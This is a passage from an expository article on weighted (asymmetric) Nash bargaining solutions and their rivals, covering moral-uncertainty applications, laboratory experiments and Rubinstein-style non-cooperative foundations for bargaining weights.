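The mathematics supports the analogy. When the weights are credences, the weighted sum of the logarithms of the gains is an expected value, so the rule maximises the expected logarithm of the gain. Splitting a theory into similar versions also barely affects the rule. Suppose a person has 40 per cent credence in one theory and 60 per cent in another. If she followed the theory she thinks most likely, she would switch sides on learning that the second comes in two nearly identical versions at 30 per cent each. Under the bargaining rule, the two exponents of 0.3 add up to 0.6.

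The analogy between theories and bargainers breaks down over the disagreement point, since there is no fact about what would happen if two theories failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several candidates, such as the worst outcome for each theory or doing nothing, and the choice among them can matter more than the credences. Suppose a theory with 99 per cent credence assigns two options gains of 1,001 and 1,000, and a theory with 1 per cent credence assigns them 0.1 and 1.1. The rule selects the second option, because disagreement would be so bad for the first theory that losing one unit makes little difference. A person with a terrible fallback also has a weak bargaining position, but it is harder to see why a terrible fallback should weaken a theory that is almost certainly true.

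The result also depends on how many decisions the bargaining covers at once. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, Jenny must choose between killing one person and letting two die, and between giving money to prevent human extinction and giving it to the homeless. She has equal credence in a utilitarian theory, on which the second choice matters far more, and in common-sense morality, on which the first matters far more. If she settles the two choices separately, she follows the rule by tossing a coin for each, and each theory's expected payoff is 0 on the scale used in the example. If she settles them together, she lets the two die and gives to prevent extinction, and each theory's payoff is 9. Negotiators often gain by linking issues, and they know which issues they are negotiating. A person deciding how to live has no such list and in practice can never consider all her choices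 together.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in 2019 that the approach is inferior to at least one version of the standard approach, which maximises expected moral value. In the published version of the paper, they leave the comparison open.

Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, uses credences differently. Each theory's representative gets a share of the person's resources in proportion to her credence in the theory, and the representatives bargain from there. The credence therefore affects what each theory could do alone, and so the disagreement point. Take the three options above and a credence of 0.8 in the first theory. With credences as exponents and a disagreement point of (0, 0), the theories get 0.8 and about 0.47. If the representatives instead start from 0.8 and 0.2 and bargain as equals, they get about 0.86 and 0.33.

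## Objections to the remaining axioms, and rival solutions with weights

Interpretations of the weight as a number of copies, a number of members or a probability all assume that it belongs in an exponent. That assumption rests on two of the axioms that Kalai kept, independence of irrelevant alternatives and scale invariance. Dropping either one leads to other bargaining rules. These also have weighted versions, but a weight of 0.6 leads to a different agreement under each.

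### Options that nobody chooses

Suppose again that two people divide 100 dollars, but the second may take no more than 50. In units of 100 dollars, the feasible set has corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (1/2, 1/2) and (0, 1/2). With equal weights, Nash's solution is (1/2, 1/2), the same as without the cap, although the first person's maximum is now twice the second's. The main alternative, proposed by Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, selects (2/3, 1/3).

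Critics of Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives axiom argue that what people can reasonably ask for depends on the most they could get. When two people divide 100 dollars without a cap, each could get all of it, and an equal division makes each give up half. If the second person's share is capped at 50 dollars, an equal division gives her the most she could get, and only the first person concedes anything. If concessions matter, the cap should reduce the second person's share. When the first person gets two thirds of the money and the second gets one third, both give up a third of their maximum.

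Nash in effect defends the axiom by letting the parties impose the cap themselves. If they would divide the full 100 dollars equally, he argues, they should be willing to agree beforehand to ignore all divisions that give the second person more than 50. That agreement is doubtful. If the second person expected the bargaining under the cap to follow Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, she would refuse the cap, because it would cost her 16.67 dollars. She has a reason to refuse unless she already believes that unchosen options do not affect the outcome, which is what the axiom asserts.

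There are other reasons to accept the axiom. If maximum gains matter, a negotiator can benefit from proposing an option that nobody will choose. In the capped problem, adding the option to give the second person all 100 dollars would raise her share under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule from a third to a half. Their rule also requires everyone to know the two extremes of the feasible set, while the tangency condition for Nash's solution requires only the disagreement point and the frontier near the agreement.

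Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced independence with individual monotonicity. This axiom requires that party 2 not end up with less when the feasible set grows so that party 1's maximum stays the same and party 2 can get at least as much as before for each gain of party 1. Nash's solution can violate this. Suppose the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the frontier runs in straight lines from (0, 100) through (75, 75) to (100, 0). If the frontier moves out to the line from (0, 100) to (100, 70), party 2 can get more than before at every positive gain of party 1, but the Nash solution moves from (75, 75) to (100, 70). The same happens at every weight for party 1 between 0.3 and 0.75, so unequal weights do not avoid the problem.

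A defender of Nash can reply that party 1's position has improved too. Beyond (75, 75), party 2 used to lose three units for each extra unit party 1 gained, and now loses 0.3. Party 1 can gain a third while party 2 loses only 7 per cent, and Nash's rule favours such exchanges. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule does not depend on this rate of exchange and gives both about 76.9.

Rachmilevitch, in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, calls a solution standard if it satisfies weak Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance. Nash's is the only standard solution that satisfies independence, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's is the only one that satisfies individual monotonicity. A theorist who wants both independence and individual monotonicity therefore has to give up one of the three standard conditions, usually scale invariance.

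### The weighted Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

With weights, the parties' fractions of their maximum gains are in the ratio α to 1 − α instead of being equal. If M₁ and M₂ are those maximum gains, the solution is the last feasible point at which

(g₁/M₁)/(g₂/M₂) = α/(1 − α).

With a weight of 0.6, the first person in the capped problem gets 75 dollars, 75 per cent of their maximum, and the second gets 25 dollars, 50 per cent of theirs.

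This formula alone does not guarantee strong Pareto optimality. Suppose two people can each receive up to 100 dollars without reducing what the other can get. With equal weights both get 100. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4 the first still gets 100, but the second gets only 66.67, and the rest is wasted. The remedy is to start from the point the formula selects and, if one party can gain more without hurting the other, raise that party's gain. *An Asymmetric Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution* (Dubra, 2001) characterises a one-parameter class of such solutions by Pareto optimality, scale invariance, individual monotonicity and a restricted form of independence. Driesen's solutions extend the class to any number of parties. If both weights are positive, both parties gain, so the solution is also strictly individually rational.

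There is a fairness argument for the symmetric Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. One simple standard of fairness is that both parties gain the same amount, and another is that both fall short of their maximum by the same amount. In the capped problem, the first standard divides the money 50 to 50 and the second divides it 75 to 25. *Fairness in Bargaining and the Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution* (Rachmilevitch 2011) shows that, for two parties, this solution is the only scale-invariant rule that never gives anyone less than the smaller of the amounts they would get under the two standards. No scale-invariant rule can guarantee this for more than two parties. The argument does not extend to unequal weights, because they are a reason to depart from both standards.

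### Comparing gains

The argument for scale invariance assumes that the outcome of bargaining depends only on the parties' preferences over agreements and lotteries. It also assumes that a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function represents only those preferences, so its zero and unit are arbitrary. Changing them therefore cannot change the agreement. Roth and Malouf (1982), in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, point out that such a theory must also give the same solution to two negotiations over entirely different things if they produce the same feasible set and disagreement point.

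Critics usually accept the second premise and reject the first. Bargainers often know things about each other that preferences leave out, such as how much money each will take home. *Rational Bargaining* gives the example of an item worth 100 dollars to one person and 50 to another. If these figures measure willingness to pay, it seems reasonable to give the item to the first person. Scale invariance rules out using the difference, because doubling the second person's utilities makes both value the item at 100. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, describes this as a split at the centre of bargaining theory. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions assume that utilities have no absolute meaning, while rules that compare or add up gains assume that utilities can be compared between people.

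One defence of the axiom is that comparisons can enter through the parties' preferences. A person who resents getting less than the other has a lower utility for unequal divisions. This changes the shape of the feasible set and leaves the axiom intact, but the economist can no longer read the feasible set off a table of payments. The axiom is also useful in practice because, as Navarro and Veszteg (2020) note in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, it lets economists state a wage negotiation in terms of the object being divided, without first fixing how each side's utility is measured.

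### Proportional solutions

Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, published in the same year as the replication paper, takes the other side of the split. A proportional solution fixes the ratio of the gains themselves. The parties start at the disagreement point and raise their utilities in the ratio p₁ to p₂ until they reach the edge of the feasible set:

x = d + ε(p₁, p₂), with ε as large as possible.

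With p₁ = p₂ this is the egalitarian solution, which gives both parties the same gain.

Proportional solutions satisfy the independence of irrelevant alternatives. They also satisfy a stronger kind of monotonicity than Kalai and Smorodinsky's: neither party loses when the feasible set grows. The old agreement is still feasible, so ε cannot fall. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule lacks this property, since removing the cap on the second person adds options but reduces the first person's amount from 66.67 to 50 dollars. *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games* (Samet and Kalai, 1985) shows that the only monotonic rules that meet some other weak axioms belong to a family that extends the proportional solutions to games with many players and coalitions.

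Proportional solutions are strictly individually rational when p₁ and p₂ are positive, because both parties gain, but they are only weakly Pareto optimal. In one of Roth and Malouf's games, the first player can have up to 60 per cent of a supply of lottery tickets and the second up to 30 per cent, independently of each other. The egalitarian solution is (30, 30), although (60, 30) would give the first player more and the second no less. With p₁ and p₂ at 0.6 and 0.4, the solution is (45, 30), which still leaves unused 15 per cent of the tickets that the first player could have had.

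Letting the first player have the extra tickets restores strong Pareto optimality but violates monotonicity. If the set grows to include (45, 45) and the points between it and the old set, the corrected egalitarian rule moves from (60, 30) to (45, 45), and the first player loses 15 points.

The weights in a proportional solution also depend on the units in which utility is measured, unlike the exponents in the asymmetric Nash solution. A ratio of 3 to 2 between gains means something only if both parties' gains are on the same scale. If we count the second person's money in half-dollars instead of dollars and keep the ratio, that person ends up with less money. So p₁ and p₂ combine the strength of the parties with the exchange rate between their utilities, and we cannot separate the two from the agreement alone.

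### Should an arbitrator toss a coin?

*Rational Bargaining* keeps scale invariance and attacks Nash's solution from another direction. An arbitrator must give one indivisible item to one of two people. Nash's symmetric solution tells her to toss a coin, and with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 it tells her to hold a lottery with those chances. But if she follows the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the value she places on a coin toss is the average of the values she places on its two results:

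½u(first person gets the item) + ½u(second person gets the item).

An average cannot exceed both of the numbers it averages, so she cannot strictly prefer the toss to both direct allocations. For the same reason, she cannot strictly prefer the 70-30 lottery to both. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule has the same difficulty.

The obvious reply is that the toss is fair and a direct allocation is not. *Rational Bargaining* answers that people may want a coin toss for reasons that don't conflict with expected utility: they may value being treated alike in public, the toss may only break a tie, or it may protect them from a biased arbitrator. To set these reasons aside, it assumes an unbiased arbitrator and people who care only about the result, and considers a device that destroys the item with probability c and otherwise allocates it by an even lottery. Nash's solution selects the device for any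 c below 1. At c = 0.9, each person has a 5 per cent chance of getting the item, and there is a 90 per cent chance that nobody gets it.

This is a strong objection to Nash's solution as advice for an arbitrator who ought to have a single consistent preference, but a weaker one to the solution as a prediction about two people bargaining for themselves. Each of them can satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and still refuse to give up the item for nothing, since a 5 per cent chance of getting it is better than none. *Rational Bargaining* also mentions the American Arbitration Association, which reports deciding clearly for one party in over 94.5 per cent of cases. But arbitrators in legal disputes must often decide who is right, which is different from sharing a gain.

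The proposed replacement is the relative utilitarian solution, whose weighted form is the rule that gave all of the 100 dollars to a person with a weight of 0.51. With weights of α and 1 − α, it maximises

α(g₁/M₁) + (1 − α)(g₂/M₂).

The main axiom of *Rational Bargaining* requires that an agreement that is best when lotteries are impossible remain among the best when they become possible. Independence of irrelevant alternatives holds only in a weaker form, for changes that leave each party's maximum unchanged. As with Nash's axioms, dropping symmetry admits too many rules, such as one that applies equal weights and settles every tie in party 1's favour. The paper therefore adds two conditions modelled on the continuity and independence axioms of expected utility, and these leave only the weighted family.

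With positive weights, the solution is strongly Pareto optimal, because making one party better off without making the other worse off raises the weighted sum. It is individually rational, because the definition considers only agreements that leave neither party below the disagreement point. It is not strictly individually rational, because one party may gain nothing over that point.

### One problem under four rules

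Suppose again that two people who value money linearly divide 100 dollars, and the second may take at most 50. The table shows the first person's amount, then the second's, for three values of the first person's weight. For the proportional solution, the weights are p₁ and p₂.

| Rule | Weight 0.4 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Nash | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 | 60 and 40 |
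| Weighted Kalai–Smorodinsky | 57.14 and 42.86 | 66.67 and 33.33 | 75 and 25 |
| Proportional | 33.33 and 50 | 50 and 50 | 60 and 40 |
| Weighted relative utilitarian | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 |

Raising the first person's weight from 0.5 to 0.6 gives that person 10 dollars more under Nash's rule, 8.33 dollars more under Kalai and Smorodinsky's, and nothing more under the relative utilitarian rule. The relative utilitarian rule counts a dollar for the second person more heavily because it is a larger part of her maximum. She gets 50 dollars until the first person's weight reaches 2/3, and nothing above that weight. When the second person's weight is 0.6 (the column for 0.4), the proportional solution leaves 16.67 dollars unallocated because giving the first person more would break the required ratio.

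The asymmetric Nash and proportional solutions give the same division at a weight of 0.6 only because both people's gains are in dollars and the frontier has a slope of −1 there. Counting the second person's gain in half-dollars would change the proportional division to 75 and 25 and leave the other solutions unchanged. An economist who saw a division of 75 to 25 would infer a weight of 0.75 from Nash's rule but 0.6 from Kalai and Smorodinsky's, so weights estimated with one rule cannot be used in another.

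A family of rules that Joel Sobel introduced in 2001, and that Rachmilevitch describes, shows how much depends on the rule. After rescaling both maximum gains to 1, each rule maximises

[½x₁^a + ½x₂^a]^(1/a)

for some number a of at most 1. The relative utilitarian solution has a = 1, Nash's is the limit as a approaches 0, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's is the limit as a falls without bound. Now replace the two halves with 0.6 and 0.4 and divide the 100 dollars without a cap. The first person gets all of it at a = 1, 69.23 dollars at a = 0.5, 60 in the limit at 0, and 55.05 at a = −1. As a falls further, the amount approaches 50 and the weights lose their effect. The weighted Kalai–Smorodinsky solution avoids this because its weights apply to the fractions themselves.

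### Laboratory tests

Experimenters have mostly tested the axioms with equal weights. Roth and Malouf review an experiment by Nydegger and Owen (1975) in which 30 pairs of undergraduates bargained face to face. Ten pairs divided a dollar, and all of them split it equally. Ten other pairs did the same even though one person could take no more than 60 cents. This supports the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule instead predicts 37.5 cents for the person with the limit and 62.5 cents for the other. The last ten pairs divided 60 poker chips, worth one cent each to one person and two cents each to the other. Scale invariance, together with the equal split of the dollar, implies 30 chips each. All ten pairs instead gave 40 chips to the first person and 20 to the second, so that each got 40 cents.

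Under the asymmetric Nash solution, the person with the cheaper chips had a weight of 2/3 in this last condition and would have had a weight of 1/2 when dividing a dollar. Kalai's theorem requires a pair of bargainers to have the same weight in both problems.

Money is not utility, however, so a risk-averse person might accept 20 chips. In a 1979 experiment, Roth and Malouf avoided this problem by having people bargain over lottery tickets. Each player had a personal prize, and holding 40 per cent of the tickets gave a player a 40 per cent chance of winning it. If the utility of the prize is 1 and the utility of no prize is 0, a player's expected utility equals their share of the tickets, whatever their attitude to risk.

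Each player took part in four games against different opponents. In two of them, both prizes were 1 dollar, and in the other two they were 1.25 and 3.75 dollars. In one game of each kind, the second player could receive at most 60 per cent of the lottery tickets. Nash's solution predicts equal shares of the tickets in all four games. When the prizes differ, equal expected winnings would require a 75 to 25 split, a difference of 50 points. Eight pairs knew only their own prizes, and their average difference was at most 2.5 points in every game. Eleven pairs knew both prizes. Their average differences were 0 and 1.9 points with equal prizes, but with unequal prizes the player with the smaller prize received on average 34.6 points more without the limit and 21.6 more with it. Scale invariance therefore seemed to hold only when players could not compare prizes.

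The 1982 experiment tested whether ignorance of the other's payoff is enough for scale invariance to hold. In 184 games, students bargained anonymously over chips through computer terminals. Some knew the value of both players' chips and others knew only the value of their own. In two of the four games, the first player gave up two chips for each chip the second received, a rescaling that everyone could see. Scale invariance, combined with equal division in the simple game, predicts that the first player would get 37.5 more chips than the second. Players who knew only the value of their own chips instead divided the chips, which they could see, roughly equally, with an average difference of between 2 and 7.3 chips in these games. When the players knew that the second player's chips were worth three times as much, the agreements moved towards equal money, and 37 of 41 efficient agreements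 lay between equal chips and equal money.

Scale invariance thus failed even under private information, although the results with lottery tickets had suggested otherwise. Limiting the second player's chips made no significant difference, which is again consistent with the independence axiom. This evidence supports Nash less than it seems to, because people who split equally also ignore a cap that leaves the equal split available.

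Roth and Malouf also tested whether people would give up gains to keep shares equal, as the egalitarian solution requires. In the game with limits of 60 and 30 per cent of the tickets, 17 of 19 pairs agreed on (60, 30) and only one on (30, 30). In a second game, the two shares could total at most 90 per cent, with at most 40 for the second player. Ten of the 19 pairs chose (50, 40), one chose the egalitarian (40, 40), four chose something else, and four failed to agree. These players knew only their own prizes, and their agreements fitted strong Pareto optimality much better than exact equality.

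Navarro and Veszteg tested more axioms at once, with 210 participants in Paris and Tokyo. Randomly matched pairs of strangers had five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens, whose eggs they sold for real money, and could exchange offers and messages freely. The number of eggs per hen, the taxes and the number of hens each person kept if the pair did not agree changed over up to 12 rounds, and both people knew each other's figures. About 86 per cent of the pairs agreed, and 99 per cent of the agreements distributed all the hens.

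In the one symmetric situation, 94 of 105 pairs divided the hens equally. When one person's hens laid twice as many eggs, the most common agreement gave that person 50 hens and the other 100, which equalised their earnings and violated scale invariance. To test independence, the experimenters taxed one person's earnings above a level that pairs had not usually reached. The usual agreement was still available, and the agreements barely changed. When the tax did rule out the usual agreement, the taxed person earned about 11 units less, as individual monotonicity requires.

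The results for individual rationality were more surprising. In five of the 12 situations, an equal split would have left one person worse off than no agreement, yet some pairs still agreed to one. Equal splits made up 32 per cent of agreements when they cost the better-placed person 17 per cent of their disagreement payoff, about 19 per cent when they cost 44 per cent, and none when they cost 62 per cent. Overall, 85 per cent of agreements were individually rational in monetary terms.

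Deal-me-out came closest to the agreements, with an average distance of 11.7, compared with 17.3 for both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions. This rule divides earnings equally unless an equal split would leave someone with less than their disagreement payoff, in which case that person gets exactly that payoff. Results were similar for another 84 participants, who bargained over tokens instead of hens.

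Navarro and Veszteg (2025), in *On welfarism and scale invariance*, tested the two parts of scale invariance separately. Moving the zero of a person's payoffs did not generally affect the agreements, but changing the unit did. Both parts held when the relevant information was private. Together with the earlier chip experiment, this suggests that the axiom holds only when people cannot see a quantity they would want to equalise.

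All these tests equate utility with a person's own money or chance of a prize. If participants also dislike inequality, changing one person's pay rate does more than change the unit of their utility, so the results do not refute an axiom about utilities. They do count against the usual practice of assuming that bargainers are selfish and applying Nash's formula to money to predict what they will do.

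Unequal weights did not make the formula fit the results of the hen experiment. Among individually rational agreements, each person's share of the total gain was most often one half. Navarro and Veszteg also estimated how many hens each participant tended to win or lose after accounting for the situation, and an advantage of more than 10 of the 150 hens was extremely rare. They conclude that the data don't support the widespread use of asymmetric solutions for this kind of bargaining. But the participants were anonymous strangers who had five minutes to bargain under identical rules for making offers, so the experiment could detect differences in personal skill but not those that come from patience or from control over the procedure.

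## Where the weight comes from: patience, proposal rights and procedure

Kalai's axioms allow every weight strictly between 0 and 1 and give no reason to expect one rather than another. To find out where a weight might come from, theorists write down the rules of a negotiation, work out how rational people would bargain under them, and compare the resulting agreement with the asymmetric Nash solution.

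Nash began this work himself in a 1953 article. He argued that a theorist can support a solution either by deriving it from axioms or by modelling the steps of a negotiation as moves in a game, and that each method helps to justify the other. Economists now call this the Nash programme. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein argue in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (1989) that both methods are needed, because axioms leave out how people bargain, while any particular game describes a procedure too specific to be common in practice.

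In Nash's own game, two people each demand an amount without knowing the other's demand. If there is enough for both demands, each gets what they asked for. Otherwise, they get their disagreement utilities. When they divide 100 dollars, demands of 50 and 50 are an equilibrium, meaning that neither person can gain by changing only their own demand. So are 70 and 30, or 99 and 1. Nash narrowed these down by assuming that the two are slightly unsure how much money there is. An extra dollar demanded by either person then raises the risk of getting nothing by the same amount. If the demands were 70 and 30, the second person would have less to lose from that risk and would ask for more. As the uncertainty shrinks, the demands approach the symmetric Nash solution.

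Many game theorists were not convinced. Anbarci and Sun quote Luce and Raiffa, who in 1957 called this step "a completely artificial mathematical escape", and Schelling, who saw no logical need for it. Later work mostly replaced the simultaneous demands with a sequence of offers.

### Who makes the offers

Theorists solve a game of this kind by looking for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each party's plan is a best response to the other's at every stage of the talks, including stages the plans would never reach. This excludes empty threats. Someone who vows to refuse anything below 90 dollars, but would accept 80 as a final offer, cannot use the vow to get 90.

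*Modeling Bargaining* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2005) shows how much the outcome can depend on who may make offers. Suppose the first person proposes a division of 100 dollars and the second can only accept or refuse. The second person does better by accepting any positive amount, so in equilibrium the first keeps everything. If the two take turns making offers for a fixed number of rounds and neither loses anything by waiting, the person who makes the last offer gets everything, because that person can refuse all the earlier ones.

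Now suppose that only the first person makes offers and there is no last round. If neither person minds delay, any division can be an equilibrium, since the second person can hold out for any amount. But if both are at all impatient, the first gets the whole 100 dollars, even if the first is far more impatient than the second. So none of these procedures singles out a weight strictly between 0 and 1.

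### Rubinstein's alternating offers

Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982) combined alternating offers with costly delay and no last round. Party 1 proposes a division. Party 2 either accepts, which ends the game, or refuses and makes a counter-offer one period later. The parties keep alternating in this way until one accepts, and neither is bound by past offers.

In the simplest version, an amount of money that arrives one period later is worth only a fraction δ of the same amount now. This fraction is the party's discount factor, δ₁ for party 1 and δ₂ for party 2. It depends on the party's yearly discount rate ρ and on the time between offers, τ years:

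δ = e^(−ρτ).

Let x be party 1's share in party 1's own proposals, and y party 1's share in party 2's proposals. A proposer has no reason to offer more than the other party could get by refusing and waiting a period, and an offer of less would fail. Each party is therefore indifferent between accepting and refusing:

1 − x = δ₂(1 − y)

y = δ₁x.

Putting the second equation into the first gives 1 − x = δ₂ − δ₁δ₂x, so the share of the party that proposes first is

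x = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂).

Binmore and colleagues credit Shaked and Sutton with a short proof that there is no other equilibrium. Let M be the most that party 1 gets as proposer in any equilibrium, and let n be the least that party 2 gets as proposer. Party 1 accepts anything above δ₁M, so n is at least 1 − δ₁M. Party 2 can refuse party 1's offer and expect at least δ₂n, so M is at most 1 − δ₂n. Together these give M ≤ 1 − δ₂ + δ₁δ₂M, so M ≤ x. The same argument with "most" and "least" exchanged shows that party 1 gets at least x as proposer.

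Suppose party 1 has a discount rate of 5 per cent a year and party 2 has a rate of 10 per cent. If a year passes between offers, δ₁ is about 0.951, δ₂ is about 0.905, and x is about 0.683. Party 1 gets 68.32 of 100 dollars when it proposes first and 64.99 when party 2 does. With monthly offers the two amounts are 66.81 and 66.53, so who proposes first hardly matters.

For a very short period, 1 − e^(−ρτ) is almost exactly ρτ. The numerator of x is then close to ρ₂τ and the denominator to (ρ₁ + ρ₂)τ, so as offers follow each other faster, x approaches

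ρ₂/(ρ₁ + ρ₂).

In the example this is 0.10/0.15, or 0.667. Party 1 is half as impatient as party 2 and gets twice as much, even though in equilibrium party 2 accepts the first offer and nobody waits. Binmore and colleagues use this limit because it removes the advantage of going first and avoids having to explain why someone who has just refused an offer would wait a fixed period before making a counteroffer.

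### Why the limit is an asymmetric Nash solution

The same result holds when the frontier is curved. Let both parties get 0 if they never agree. Write (u₁, u₂) for the pair of gains in party 1's proposal and (v₁, v₂) for the pair in party 2's. The indifference conditions become

v₁ = δ₁u₁

u₂ = δ₂v₂.

Raise both sides of the first condition to the power 1/ρ₁ and both sides of the second to the power 1/ρ₂. Since δ₁ = e^(−ρ₁τ) and δ₂ = e^(−ρ₂τ), both discount factors turn into the same number, e^(−τ):

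v₁^(1/ρ₁) = e^(−τ) × u₁^(1/ρ₁)

u₂^(1/ρ₂) = e^(−τ) × v₂^(1/ρ₂).

Moving from party 2's proposal to party 1's therefore multiplies one factor of the weighted product by e^τ and divides the other by e^τ, so that

u₁^(1/ρ₁) × u₂^(1/ρ₂) = v₁^(1/ρ₁) × v₂^(1/ρ₂).

Along the frontier of a convex set, the weighted product rises up to the asymmetric Nash solution and then falls, so two different points with the same product must lie on opposite sides of the solution. As τ shrinks, both discount factors approach 1 and the two proposals converge on the solution between them. Dividing the exponents by their sum gives party 1's weight as ρ₂/(ρ₁ + ρ₂). In the example with yearly offers, the weighted product is about 52.88 at both proposals, compared with a maximum of about 52.91 at 66.67 dollars.

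The proof requires that the indifference conditions have only one solution. Binmore and colleagues note that concave utility functions are enough for this.

They also warn against reading too much into the exponents. Suppose party 1 values an amount a after t years at a × e^(−0.05t). Squaring this gives a² × e^(−0.10t), which ranks all combinations of amounts and dates in the same order. With the squared utility, both parties discount at 10 per cent, and the agreement is the symmetric Nash solution for the utilities a² and 1 − a. The product a²(1 − a) is largest at a = 2/3, as before. We can rescale utilities this way if they represent only a person's attitude to delay, but not if they are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, because squaring those would change the person's attitude to risk. The predicted agreement is the same on either scale, but whether we attribute it to unequal weights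 or to different utility functions depends on which scale we use.

### Impatience and the risk of breakdown

People may also settle because they fear that the talks will collapse. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, compared this motive with impatience. In their breakdown model, delay itself costs nothing, but each refusal carries a probability p that the talks end for good, for instance because a third party takes the deal. If the parties then get b₁ and b₂, the indifference conditions are

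v₁ − b₁ = (1 − p)(u₁ − b₁)

u₂ − b₂ = (1 − p)(v₂ − b₂).

Here, refusing an offer shrinks both parties' gains in the same proportion, so the unweighted product of their gains is the same under both proposals. As p falls towards zero, the agreement approaches the symmetric Nash solution with b as the disagreement point. Because the parties face lotteries, their utilities are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, as in Nash's model.

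Nash's formula therefore applies differently in the two models. If impatience drives the parties to agree, the weights depend on their discount rates, and the disagreement point is what they get while they keep bargaining. If a shared risk of breakdown drives them to agree, the weights are equal, and differences in their attitudes to risk affect only the shape of the feasible set.

In most negotiations both motives are present. Let λ be the rate at which talks break down, in expected breakdowns per year. In their 1989 survey, Binmore and colleagues give party i an exponent of 1/(λ + ρᵢ), so party 1's weight is

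α = (λ + ρ₂)/(2λ + ρ₁ + ρ₂).

With discount rates of 5 and 10 per cent, the weight is 0.667 when λ is zero and 0.6 when λ is 0.05. If the talks have a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each day, λ is about 3.7 and the weight is about 0.503. House sales and takeover bids often carry a risk of this size, so ordinary differences in patience should hardly matter there. They could matter in a long dispute between parties who have no one else to deal with.

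The equal weights in the breakdown model also depend on how people assess risk. In *The Time-Preference Nash Solution*, Dagan, Volij and Winter (2001) discuss two people who divide a sum of money and who discount probabilities more heavily than expected utility theory allows. Each values a chance p of receiving x at p^k × x, with k above 1. If k is 2, a half chance of 100 dollars is worth 25 dollars for certain. When fear of a breakdown drives the agreement, the weights are 1/k₁ and 1/k₂, so a person with k equal to 2 gets twice as much as a person with k equal to 4. When impatience drives the agreement, the same two people split the money equally if they discount the future equally.

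The form of the waiting cost also matters. Rubinstein also considered parties who lose a fixed amount in every round instead of a percentage. If each round costs party 1 ten cents and party 2 eleven cents, party 1 gets all 100 dollars. If the costs are the other way round, party 1 gets only ten cents, even though it makes the first offer. The first outcome is a dictatorial solution and the second is very close to one, and a difference of one cent is enough to switch between them. If the costs are equal, there are many equilibria, and if the costs are also small, some of these equilibria involve delay.

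Anbarci and Sun point out a problem with how economists have used the 1986 results. Those results led to a rapid increase in the use of asymmetric weights in models of job search and trade, and authors cite the results to justify the weights. But to keep their models simple, most of these authors assume that workers and firms, or buyers and sellers, discount the future at the same rate. Impatience would then give each side a weight of one half, so any other weight needs a different source.

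### The right to make the next offer

Bargaining weight may come from a better chance of making proposals. Suppose that a draw before each round gives party 1 the right to propose with probability 0.7, whoever proposed last, and that each refusal ends the talks with probability 0.1. Before each draw, party 1 expects 70 of the 100 dollars. When party 1 proposes, party 2 accepts 27 dollars, which is 90 per cent of the 30 it expects if the talks continue, so party 1 keeps 73. When party 2 proposes, party 1 accepts 63, which is 90 per cent of 70. Party 1's average share is 0.7 × 73 + 0.3 × 63 = 70, and as the risk of a breakdown falls, its share under either proposal approaches 70.

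Laruelle and Valenciano in 2008, and Miyakawa separately, proved that for any number of parties, fixed probabilities of proposing become the weights in an asymmetric Nash solution. Britz, Herings and Predtetchinski (2010), in *Non-cooperative Support for the Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solution*, extended the result to cases where the next proposer depends on the last one. For example, if party 1 proposes next with probability 0.8 after its own proposals and 0.4 after party 2's, it makes two thirds of the proposals in the long run, and its weight is 2/3. Who proposes first makes no difference in the limit. Strict alternation gives each party half of the proposals and hence equal weights, as in Rubinstein's game with two equally patient parties.

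The reason is that a proposer offers each of the others what they would expect after a refusal and keeps the rest. When a breakdown is very unlikely, all the proposals are close together, and the frontier between them is almost straight. On a straight frontier, the parties can exchange utility at a fixed rate, so the calculation for the 100 dollars applies to the gains converted at that rate. This is also why the frontier must be smooth when three or more parties bargain. A corner has no single exchange rate, and Kultti and Vartiainen have shown that the agreement may then fail to approach the Nash solution.

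Britz and colleagues assume that each party always makes the same proposals and responds only to the current offer and its proposer. With three or more parties, this assumption excludes many equilibria. Shaked constructed a game in which three people take turns to propose and a delay of one round leaves money worth at least half as much to them. Without the assumption, every possible division is an equilibrium outcome of this game. If someone asks for more than the expected division allows, one of the others refuses because they now expect the whole sum in the next round. In their 1989 survey, Binmore and colleagues doubt that simplicity justifies such an assumption, at least in Rubinstein's game. It would mean, for example, that after one player has demanded 60 per cent in every round so far, the other still expects an offer of 50 per cent.

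### Leftover money, threats and confidence

In 1991, Carlsson studied a version of Nash's demand game in which people make small errors in stating their demands. If the demands leave some money unclaimed, a fixed rule divides it. According to Britz and colleagues, the agreement approaches an asymmetric Nash solution as the errors vanish, and the rule determines the weights.

Unexpectedly, the party that would receive the smaller share of any unclaimed money is the more aggressive one and ends up with more. Suppose that party 1 would receive 30 per cent of this money and party 2 the other 70 per cent. By demanding one more dollar, party 1 adds only 70 cents to what it gets, because 30 cents of that dollar would have come to it anyway. Party 2 adds only 30 cents. The extra dollar raises the risk of incompatible demands by the same amount in both cases, and if the demands are incompatible, each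 party loses its whole gain. Both parties can therefore be content with their demands only if party 1's gain and party 2's gain are in the ratio 70 to 30.

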